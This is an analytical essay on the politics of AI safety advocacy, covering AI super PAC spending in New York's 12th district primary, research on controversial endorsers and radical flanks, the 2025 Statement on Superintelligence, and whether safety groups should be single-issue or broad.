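Organisations that reject the AI safety label can still cooperate on a particular bill. When more than 130 groups opposed the Great American AI Act in June 2026, they signed a letter about state laws and didn't have to call themselves part of AI safety. This kind of cooperation can add votes, but it doesn't answer the charge of elitism because the safety field stays as narrow as before.

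### The money in New York's 12th district

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026 tested how concentrated AI money looks in a campaign. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. His main opponent was another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

Most of the AI money in the race came from super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table also includes former mayor Michael Bloomberg's support for Lasher.

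| Source | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Mostly other Public First bodies | $13.2 million or $15.0 million for Bores |
| You Can Push Back | The cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million for Bores |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | $2.5 million for Bores |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Mostly Leading the Future | $8.2 million against Bores |
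| Michael Bloomberg | Himself | At least $10 million for Lasher |

The figures for DREAM NYC, You Can Push Back and Bloomberg come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, and the figure for Think Big comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The two amounts for Public First come from trackers based on Federal Election Commission filings. Transformer's tracker had $15.03 million at the start of December, while Citation Needed's *Public First* (2026) has $13.2 million. Late or amended filings may explain the gap. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026) lists five digital purchases of exactly $114,285 on 16 June, some of which may be duplicates. By either figure, Public First outspent Leading the Future in the race by at least $5 million.

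Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $6.47 million in total spending against Bores as of 10 June. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed only $3.90 million for him as of the same day. Public First therefore spent roughly 70% to 75% of its money in the last two weeks. You Can Push Back had even less varied donors than Public First. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Larsen supplied all but $1,500 of the $3.5 million it had received by the end of May.

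Each side attacked the other's connections. Think Big ran an advert about the immigration enforcement work of Bores's former employer, the data company Palantir. City & State (2026) reports that Bores denied working on the immigration contract and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Bores called Think Big's backers "tech billionaires" in an article for The Nation, *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). The figure in the headline is higher than the filings show.

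But his own supporters included people who had become rich from AI. Transformer has reported that Anthropic's corporate donations can't be used to influence elections, and describes the company as funding the Public First network indirectly. Anthropic's staff faced no such restriction, and Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million from them to the network's committees in May and June, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

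Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He treated a network that calls itself pro-safety and one that wants lighter regulation as the same kind of outsider.

The race shows that a lot of money from a few donors can't guarantee a safety candidate a seat, and that an opponent can use the source of that money against him even if his platform is broad. Bores proposed safety tests for frontier models, but also payments to people who lose work to AI, funded partly by taxing its use. Lasher still used Bores's funding against him.

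The result can't show that the money caused Bores to lose. Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for decades. Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending was about $19 million to $21 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher, a much smaller gap than the AI totals suggest. An April poll had Bores losing by nine points, and he lost by two. The late spending may have narrowed the gap, but he might have lost by the same margin without Public First.

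The vote was not a clear verdict on AI policy either, because Lasher backed a national moratorium on building data centres and promised to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance. Researchers could learn more about the effect of funding by showing voters the same AI safety candidate with different donors, such as an AI company, a union or thousands of small contributors.

Leicht concludes from the race that AI company employees should fund many organisations with different politics, which could make it harder for opponents to campaign against AI safety money as a single bloc. He expects these employees to have much more to give once their employers sell shares to the public. He admits that readers may find this plan undemocratic and elitist, and says he doesn't like "the moral aesthetics" either. Under his plan, the same small group of people would still choose which views to fund.

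## How controversial partners affect a campaign's reputation

Reputational spillover occurs when what people know about one organisation changes how they see another. Money can cause it. For example, Micah Lasher could attack Alex Bores's donors without disputing his proposals on AI safety. A shared letter, a joint event or a single employee can also cause spillover.

People who know little about a policy may judge it by who endorses it. Opponents may publicise a partnership that few would otherwise have noticed. A partner may also do something later that people blame on everyone who worked with them. A campaign can ask voters what they think of an endorser before accepting the endorsement, but it can't control what opponents publicise or know what the endorser will do later.

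The formula for comparing bills leaves out damage to a campaign's reputation, because that damage affects later bills. Suppose a partner raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 13% but lowers the chance of each of the next five bills by one percentage point. If all six bills are equally valuable, the partner does more harm than good, because the total loss of five points on the later bills exceeds the three-point gain on the first.

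A controversial partner can also make a claim more believable. If Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both support a warning about AI, neither is likely to be doing the other a favour. Suppose a voter thinks the warning has a 30% chance of being sound, and that Bannon and Rice would each endorse 70% of sound warnings and 40% of unsound ones. One endorsement raises her estimate to 43%. A second raises it to 57% if it comes from an opponent who decided independently, but leaves it at 43% if it comes from an ally who always copies the first endorser.

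Support from political enemies makes a warning about AI more credible only if they have no other motive in common. A voter who thinks two signatories would both support any attack on technology companies learns little from the second signature. And someone who thinks Steve Bannon is usually wrong may trust the warning less once he has signed it.

### Experiments with disliked endorsers

In experiments, endorsements from people the audience dislikes often backfire. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on Covid-19 messages with 85,191 Americans. Two tested endorsements of vaccines, one on 14,946 people in October 2020, before vaccines were available, and one on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated in April 2021. In the first, Donald Trump's endorsement made Republicans more willing to get vaccinated and Democrats less willing.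 Endorsements from other people often had no effect or made people less willing. In the second, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden reduced willingness among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. When plain information about vaccines increased willingness, it did so by similar amounts among supporters of both parties.

Cross-party endorsements can also reduce public support for a policy. In two survey experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people supported a hypothetical trade agreement significantly less when the opposing party endorsed it.

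*Converting the “union curious”?* tested how endorsements affected support for an Illinois amendment on workers' rights. It reports that Democrats were 11.3% more likely than other people to support the amendment after an endorsement from their public-sector allies. But its estimates imply that this endorsement raised Democrats' support by about 1 point and lowered everyone else's by about 10, though both figures are imprecise. An endorsement from Republicans' private-sector allies didn't win Republicans over.

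Endorsing can also damage the endorser's reputation. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment in which some participants learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was and 0.63 lower on impartiality. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly. Signing a letter alongside Bannon is a much weaker political act than endorsing a candidate, but a research organisation that both parties trust has a lot of trust to lose.

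These results apply only partly to signatures on an open letter. Trump is better known than almost any signatory, and people had strong feelings about him before the experiments began. An open letter can also have thousands of names, so its effect may depend on the two or three that a headline mentions. But most people have thought less about superintelligence than about vaccines, which could make them more willing to follow an endorser.

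A long list of names may not persuade many people by itself. Arceneaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Popularity or Partisanship* that neither signs of a social media message's popularity nor signs of its source's credibility changed the political attitudes of adults or teenagers.

### What a radical faction does for a moderate one

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether militants hurt a campaign that shares their cause but doesn't work with them. In one experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups, and in another, 1,656 people read about two climate groups. In both experiments, one group had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical tactics, such as damaging companies' property. Everyone read the same description of the other group, which was moderate.

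The moderate group did slightly better when the other group used radical tactics. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published averages.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Identification with it | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Support for it | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | +0.13 |

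These effects are small. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. But in the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly four times the moderate group's gain.

Radical aims didn't change support for the moderate group in either experiment. This provides little evidence for some campaigners' hope that demanding a complete ban on advanced AI will make audits look reasonable.

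The moderate groups in the experiments also had no ties to the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could weaken or even reverse the benefit by convincing the public that the two groups are one. They add that participants read about both groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in the news. The experiments are therefore better evidence for keeping apart from militants than for signing a letter with them. The experiments also provide little evidence about partners like Bannon, who is controversial mainly for his other politics rather than his tactics on AI.

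### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. The text didn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

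The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mixture of supporters. They include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI also signed. The list grew from more than 800 names at launch to 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

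The odd pairings attracted reporters. The Associated Press story by O'Brien (2025) was headlined *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Gizmodo's headline, *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, suggested a partnership, though the two men had only signed the same statement. The statement also reached conservative readers through Turning Point USA, a right-wing youth organisation, which published a neutral account of it. But nobody can tell how much of this coverage depended on Bannon, because a statement signed by a prince and five Nobel laureates would have made news anyway.

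Two prominent critics attacked the demand rather than the people making it. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. Ball argued that enforcing it might require a global body with dangerous powers, and that research could hardly continue under a rule requiring proof of safety first. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, insisted it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", so even its supporters didn't all describe it the same way.

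There were attacks by association, but they were about money. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The headline of Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes what he alleged as a $1 billion plot to brainwash people.

There is no good evidence that the statement changed public opinion. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the survey ran from 29 September to 5 October, before the launch, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). The March 2026 poll published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration found 69% support for a similar prohibition, but it surveyed likely voters instead of all adults and worded the question differently,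 so the five-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

Some lawmakers did sign or cite the statement. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, signed it. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the statement's demand and attributes it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio "and other tech leaders". Bannon's signature evidently didn't prevent Sanders, a left-wing senator, from using the text, since he could leave Bannon's name out.

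The statement has had modest influence on legislation. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the moratorium bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to what the signatories wanted, but the September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention the statement. The two sponsors instead cited recent break-ins by AI agents and companies' earlier promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. The break-ins are a likelier cause of the bill than the statement, which came out the year before.

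### The one-sentence statement of 2023

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't ask for a law or a pause, so the heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, could sign without accepting any limit on their companies. None of the three is among the prominent supporters named in the institute's 2025 press release.

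The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI tied safety campaigners to a controversial partner, the AI companies whose leaders signed it. Their signatures made the warning harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. They also helped critics who suspected that talk of extinction served the companies, since OpenAI's Sam Altman could warn about the danger and keep building the systems.

Mowshowitz, who signed both statements, thinks an earlier letter did more damage. He declined to sign that letter, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause. He writes that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. If he is right, a coalition's demands can hurt a group's reputation even if the group stays out of the coalition. But he is one participant in the argument, and those opponents might have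 found something else to mock.

### Militant rhetoric and violence

The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he said the right response to the AI race was to go to AI companies' labs and "burn them down". The Center said the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the danger.

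The Center could end the association by dismissing an employee, but PauseAI didn't have that option in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, an online forum open to the public. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

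Industry figures blamed a much larger group than PauseAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and others attributed the attack to incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The term could apply to almost anyone who warns about extinction, including people who had never heard of PauseAI's server.

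It isn't clear how the attack affected the movement's reputation. Transformer quotes social media users who cheered the attacker, so some people outside AI safety were less shocked than the people inside it, but a few comments don't show what the wider public thought. The radical-flank experiments suggest that peaceful groups could look better next to a violent one if people see them as separate. The suspect's messages on PauseAI's server make it harder for people to see PauseAI that way.

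Promptly condemning violence probably helps. Simpson and colleagues expect that a moderate group would benefit more if it openly distanced itself from radicals, although they didn't test this. A single organisation can write a condemnation in an hour, while a coalition of 40 might need days to agree on one. A coalition could avoid this delay by agreeing on its position on violence when it forms.

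### AI companies as partners

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how moral campaigners and businesses can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups didn't need to meet. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public while pleasing the bootleggers.

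In AI politics, the safety groups would be the Baptists, and the bootlegger would be a company that supports safety rules because they hurt its rivals more than itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Anthropic and the safety movement do share backers, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in the company. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

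Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends largely on whom it covers. Suppose an audit costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.1% for one earning $5 billion, so requiring audits of everyone would protect the larger company. But California's SB 53 places most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for those above $5 billion. These thresholds mostly spare small competitors. A company just above $500 million could still reasonably object, because a $5 million duty would cost it about 1% of its revenue, compared with 0.01% for a company earning $50 billion.

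The large companies also disagree about what they want, as they did over SB 1047. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing". He also wanted tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models, although he didn't support a blanket ban. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

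The accusation against Anthropic is most plausible for the controls on distillation, which could hold back cheaper Chinese competitors. It is weaker for mandatory testing, since Anthropic would have to submit its own models. Nvidia has interests too, because people who run open models need chips. A company may profit from a position whether or not the position is right, so campaigners have to examine each clause separately.

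An alliance with an AI company can damage a safety group's reputation even if the group isn't campaigning for the company's benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, said that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many of them were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. A group could partly answer this concern by campaigning for at least one rule that its corporate ally opposes.

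### How much association each arrangement creates

A group can work with a controversial partner in one organisation, sign a statement with him, or make a similar demand separately.

| Arrangement | What opponents can point to | What the group can do if the partner disgraces himself |
|---|---|---|
| Joint organisation | Shared staff, money or leaders | Expel him or leave, and explain why it chose him |
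| Joint statement | Both names under one demand | Condemn him, though the old list remains public |
| Parallel action | Similar demands in separate documents | Usually point out that it never worked with him |

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, as Curi reported. This put them at odds with the prevailing view in the White House. A safety group that wanted the same tests could cite their letter to a Republican senator without signing alongside Bannon. However, one signatory, Brendan Steinhauser, was from a safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI.

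Separate letters can also be better evidence that enemies really agree, because each side has chosen its own words. But voters have to hear about both letters to learn of the agreement, and a joint statement makes it much easier for them to find out.

Reporters may describe people as allies even when they act separately. Before Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders's spokesperson said that the two men wouldn't share the stage and weren't coordinating. Il Foglio reported this, but titled its article *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). The article also credited the two men with organising the event, but the Future of Life Institute had organised it.

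## Single-issue and multi-issue organisations

An organisation's breadth is the range of issues it spends its own staff time and money on, which is different from the breadth of the alliances it joins. A group with one demand might sign a letter with unions and later lobby alongside defence hawks, while an organisation that works on twenty issues might only have partners from one side of politics. A safety group can limit its ties to controversial partners by staying a separate organisation and joining others only for particular campaigns.

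An organisation's choice of alliances may matter a lot for its influence. *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (Masket, 2013) describes Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz's research on 115 groups involved in a 2003 American law on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. Groups gained influence when the coalitions they joined placed them between other groups in the network of alliances.

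Suppose a safety group is in one coalition with two unions and another with two defence think tanks, and the unions and think tanks have no other contact. All four pairings of a union with a think tank are then connected only through the safety group. Joining a third coalition with the same unions would add no new pairings. If a church organisation joined both coalitions, it would provide a second route between each pair, and the safety group's score on the usual measure would fall from four to two. A group therefore can't fully control its position, which also depends on whom other groups work with.

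### Issue niches

William Browne, a political scientist who studied American farm lobbies, argued in 1990 that interest groups look for an issue niche, a narrow subject on which few others are active. Baumgartner and Leech's *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (2001) reports that 92% of the 402 issues Browne examined affected only a particular commodity, product or stage of food production. Most of the groups he studied concentrated on such issues and tried to avoid conflict.

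Baumgartner and Leech also found many quiet issues in Washington. In a random sample of 137 issues from lobbying reports filed for 1996, the median issue attracted 15 groups, but eight issues attracted more than 300 each. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of the lobbying, and the quieter half for less than 3%. A group that wants a few lines of text may well get them on a quiet issue but may go unnoticed on one that attracts 300 groups.

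In *Outside the Issue Niche* (2004), Heaney challenged Browne's account, arguing that a group's identity has several dimensions, including whom it represents and what it works on. Legislators might consult a pensioners' organisation about drug prices, housing or fraud because it represents pensioners, even if other groups know more about each subject.

| | If identity rests on an issue niche | If identity has several dimensions |
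|---|---|---|
| Access | Legislators consult the group on its one subject | Legislators may also consult it about anything that affects the people it represents |
| Membership | Groups with different issues don't compete for the same members | Members may stay when the group changes issues |
| Fundraising | Donors know what they are paying for, but may leave once the issue fades | Donors have more reasons to give, and more reasons to object |

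(The predictions about membership and fundraising are mostly inferences from the two accounts.)

A single-issue group doesn't necessarily have a niche in Browne's sense. A group that works only on superintelligence can become known for its expertise, but it still faces strong opposition because some of the world's richest companies care about how governments regulate advanced AI.

Some parts of AI policy are closer to Browne's farm issues. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks some measures already popular in both parties might get 70 to 90 Senate votes. One of his examples is making companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese theft. A small group could work on that alone and perhaps meet little resistance, but it would solve only part of the problem.

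### Prohibition, drunk driving and the Sierra Club

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, judged politicians by how they voted on alcohol. It supported Republicans and Democrats, including some who drank. In 1905 it campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who lost to a Democrat even though other Republicans won statewide offices.

A small group of voters can decide an election if they ignore every issue but one. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and 3% of the electorate would switch to his opponent over alcohol. He would lose 49% to 51%. A multi-issue organisation would find it harder to move those voters, because the opponent might be worse on its other issues.

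The Anti-Saloon League's agenda was narrow, but it had support in both parties and a large network of Protestant churches that provided money and access to their congregations. An AI safety group could judge candidates on a single issue, as the League did, and still lack a comparable bloc of voters. The League also benefited from the federal income tax, introduced in 1913, which made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and from the First World War, which turned many Americans against German-American brewers. The states ratified a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, so even a major legislative victory may not last.

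Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. The group used a different method, campaigning for rules that anyone could check. A 1984 federal law withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and a 2000 law did the same to states that didn't adopt a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%. Every state eventually complied with both.

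A numerical demand makes it hard for legislators to claim falsely that they have met it. A yearly audit or a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would have the same advantage. But it is easier to tell whether a rule has passed than whether it has saved lives. American deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers roughly halved between the early 1980s and the early 2010s, but safer cars and wider use of seatbelts also helped. The effects of a law against AI catastrophe would be even harder to measure.

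The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded in 1892, is the usual warning against a broad agenda. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that it had given up its sole focus on climate change and then torn itself apart. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the article, *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the Club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it had in 2019, and had laid off staff three times since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit.

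Blackford (2025) disputes much of this in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*. She puts the Club's members and supporters at 3.38 million, whereas a 60% loss would leave only 1.6 million. Her figure includes active email lists, however, and the Club has changed how it counts, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. She also says the Club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, but American consumer prices rose by about 28% over that period. If the Club raised more than about $71 million in 2017, its income grew more slowly than prices. She adds that its 2019 income was unusually high because it recorded several years of gifts at once.

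Even if the decline was as large as the newspaper reported, the broader agenda may not have caused it. Karpf (2025), who studies political organisations, blames other things in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, though he sits on the Club's board and so has a stake in the argument. He says Donald Trump's first election brought environmental groups a rush of supporters, while his second didn't. He also thinks the pandemic did particular damage to organisations like the Club, whose volunteers help lead them and need to meet in person. He thinks the newspaper mistook arguments over how the Club treated its staff and volunteers for a change in what it campaigned for.

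Karpf adds that the Club has widened its agenda before. When it took up pesticides in the 1960s, one director complained that it was losing focus. Karpf thinks later events showed that the director was wrong.

McDonnell (2026), in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*, partly supports both sides. Many environmental groups had money problems, which suggests a cause outside the Club. But he thinks the Club made its situation worse by policing members' language and getting drawn into disputes over the Middle East and police brutality. Blackford told him that membership was rising again and that the Club had no plans to narrow its agenda. She argued that coal plants are mostly in poor communities and communities of colour, so the Club needs good relations there to close them.

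She also accepted that any position gains some supporters and loses others. If each of ten new positions independently drove away 3% of the existing members, an organisation would lose 26% of them. The best test would be to compare environmental groups that widened their agendas with similar groups that didn't, over the same years.

Famous successes are a poor guide to which kind of organisation does better, because people forget most of the failures. Suppose 1,000 single-issue groups each have a 2% chance of a famous victory and 100 broad groups each have a 10% chance. On average, 20 single-issue groups and 10 broad groups would win, so two thirds of the famous winners would be single-issue groups, even though each broad group was five times as likely to win.

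### What AI groups ask for and what they have achieved

The AI groups differ in what they ask for as well as in how many issues they cover.

| Group | Range of issues | Output anyone can check | Effect on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Superintelligence and the most powerful AI | 125 British parliamentarians signed its statement by May 2026 | None yet |
| PauseAI | A pause on the most advanced AI, whatever a member's reason for wanting it | Half of about 300 marchers in London, by its own count | None yet |
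| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Frontier safety, children, workers, artists and civil rights | Released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers against the Great American AI Act | Sponsors later narrowed the preemption clause, perhaps partly because of the campaign |
| Encode | Frontier safety and harms to young people | Sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 | SB 53 became law |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence, plus a declaration with 33 principles on AI | 313 organisations signed the declaration | None yet, though Sanders's office quoted its 2025 statement in a bill summary |

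Encode has the clearest legislative result in SB 53, but the law requires much less of companies than a ban on superintelligence would, so Encode's success doesn't show that broader groups are more effective. Encode also fits Heaney's account better than Browne's, since it can move between working on chatbots and frontier models while still representing young people.

PauseAI and ARI also differ in their ties to the industry. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that all frontier companies are in the same dangerous race, and criticised safety advocates who treat some of them as "good guys". Leicht describes ARI as connected to the Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

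ControlAI has published the most detailed figures. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. Its small parliamentary team in Britain started in December 2024 with no contacts there. About half of the politicians it met who didn't already support its campaign signed afterwards.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, compares ControlAI's British campaign with eight others. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. By its count, ControlAI signed up about eight parliamentarians a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, averaged about four. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign averaged about ten over three and a half years, although its supporters in Parliament only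 had to sign a motion.

The Big Ask also achieved its aim when the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth works on many environmental issues, but this campaign had one main demand and the backing of more than 100 organisations. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. It shows how a broad organisation can run a narrow campaign with a large alliance. However, the comparison covers only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it can't show how often signatures produce no result.

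ControlAI's signatures have led to activity in Parliament but not to a law. In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would have let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach.

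One reason for the gap between signatures and laws may be that ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who can't commit the government. By lgonza's count, the AI industry had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Meetings don't prove influence, but ministers are much better placed than backbenchers to get a bill passed.

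### Dividing the work

A narrow group might keep pressing a demand while broader groups build alliances around it, and continue even if those groups traded the demand away. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky 2007), a study of the gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender movement in Chicago, found that activists combined organisations with very different approaches into a shared movement identity. This shows that separate, specialised groups can see themselves as parts of one movement, but not that the arrangement wins more laws.

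Dividing the work probably requires some agreement on the aim. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement could use many different tactics because its members all wanted to slow and reverse warming. AI campaigners have no such shared aim, and even safety groups disagree on whether slower development would help. Miotti, writing for ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat. An alliance negotiating over audits can't rely on ControlAI to defend them, because ControlAI is campaigning for a ban on superintelligent AI.

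Keeping to the same subject is easier than keeping to the same policy, and even ControlAI has done only the former across countries. Its *Campaign Statement* for Britain calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, while in Canada it asks lawmakers to support an international ban on superintelligence. A British MP could sign the statement and still oppose Sobel's bill.

Staying on one subject may help ControlAI get meetings. Max Winga, who works on its messaging, advises AI experts to stay non-partisan. If someone asks about deepfakes or the environment, he suggests summarising the main positions and then explaining whether and how extinction risk is relevant. He thinks politicians respect people who stay within their expertise.

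Broad groups may find it harder to look neutral, now that so many American interest groups take positions outside their own fields. But Furnas and Lorenz, in *Politicizing Pluralism*, suggest that interest groups didn't start the country's partisan polarisation. Karpf makes a similar claim about the environmental movement, which he says became more progressive because Republican leaders turned against its cause. So a narrow agenda may not protect a safety group if one party decides to oppose AI regulation.

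### Many organisations or few

Leicht wants AI company employees to fund many safety organisations whose successes and failures don't depend on each other. He thinks too few groups in Washington could use the employees' money well. Donors also disagree with each other. Some want companies to keep their most advanced models inside the laboratory, while others think releasing them gradually to the public is the only safe way to learn. A few large groups would have to ignore many of these views.

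His political argument is that different politicians will listen to different people. A Republican outsider might avoid donors with Democratic roots, and a left-wing populist might avoid anyone linked to an AI company. He also thinks nobody yet knows the best policy or how best to explain it, so competition between groups would be useful. He adds that once a group has persuaded a few politicians to adopt its message, giving it more money achieves much less.

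As Leicht presents it, the case for consolidation is that one well-funded network can identify where power lies and put all its resources there. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion. A safety movement that wants to win should therefore commit to that alliance.

Whether many groups are better than one large organisation depends partly on how many of them have to succeed. Suppose one large organisation would have a 50% chance of getting a useful law passed. If the same money could pay for five independent groups with a 20% chance each, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. If each had only a 10% chance, that would fall to 41%, and the large organisation would be the better choice.

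But a federal law may pass only if several groups all succeed. Suppose one group has a 50% chance of winning over enough Republican senators and another has a 50% chance of keeping the Democrats united. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both groups succeed is only 25%. Having a variety of groups then helps only if it raises the individual chances, for example because a conservative group can persuade Republicans who wouldn't meet anyone from ARI.

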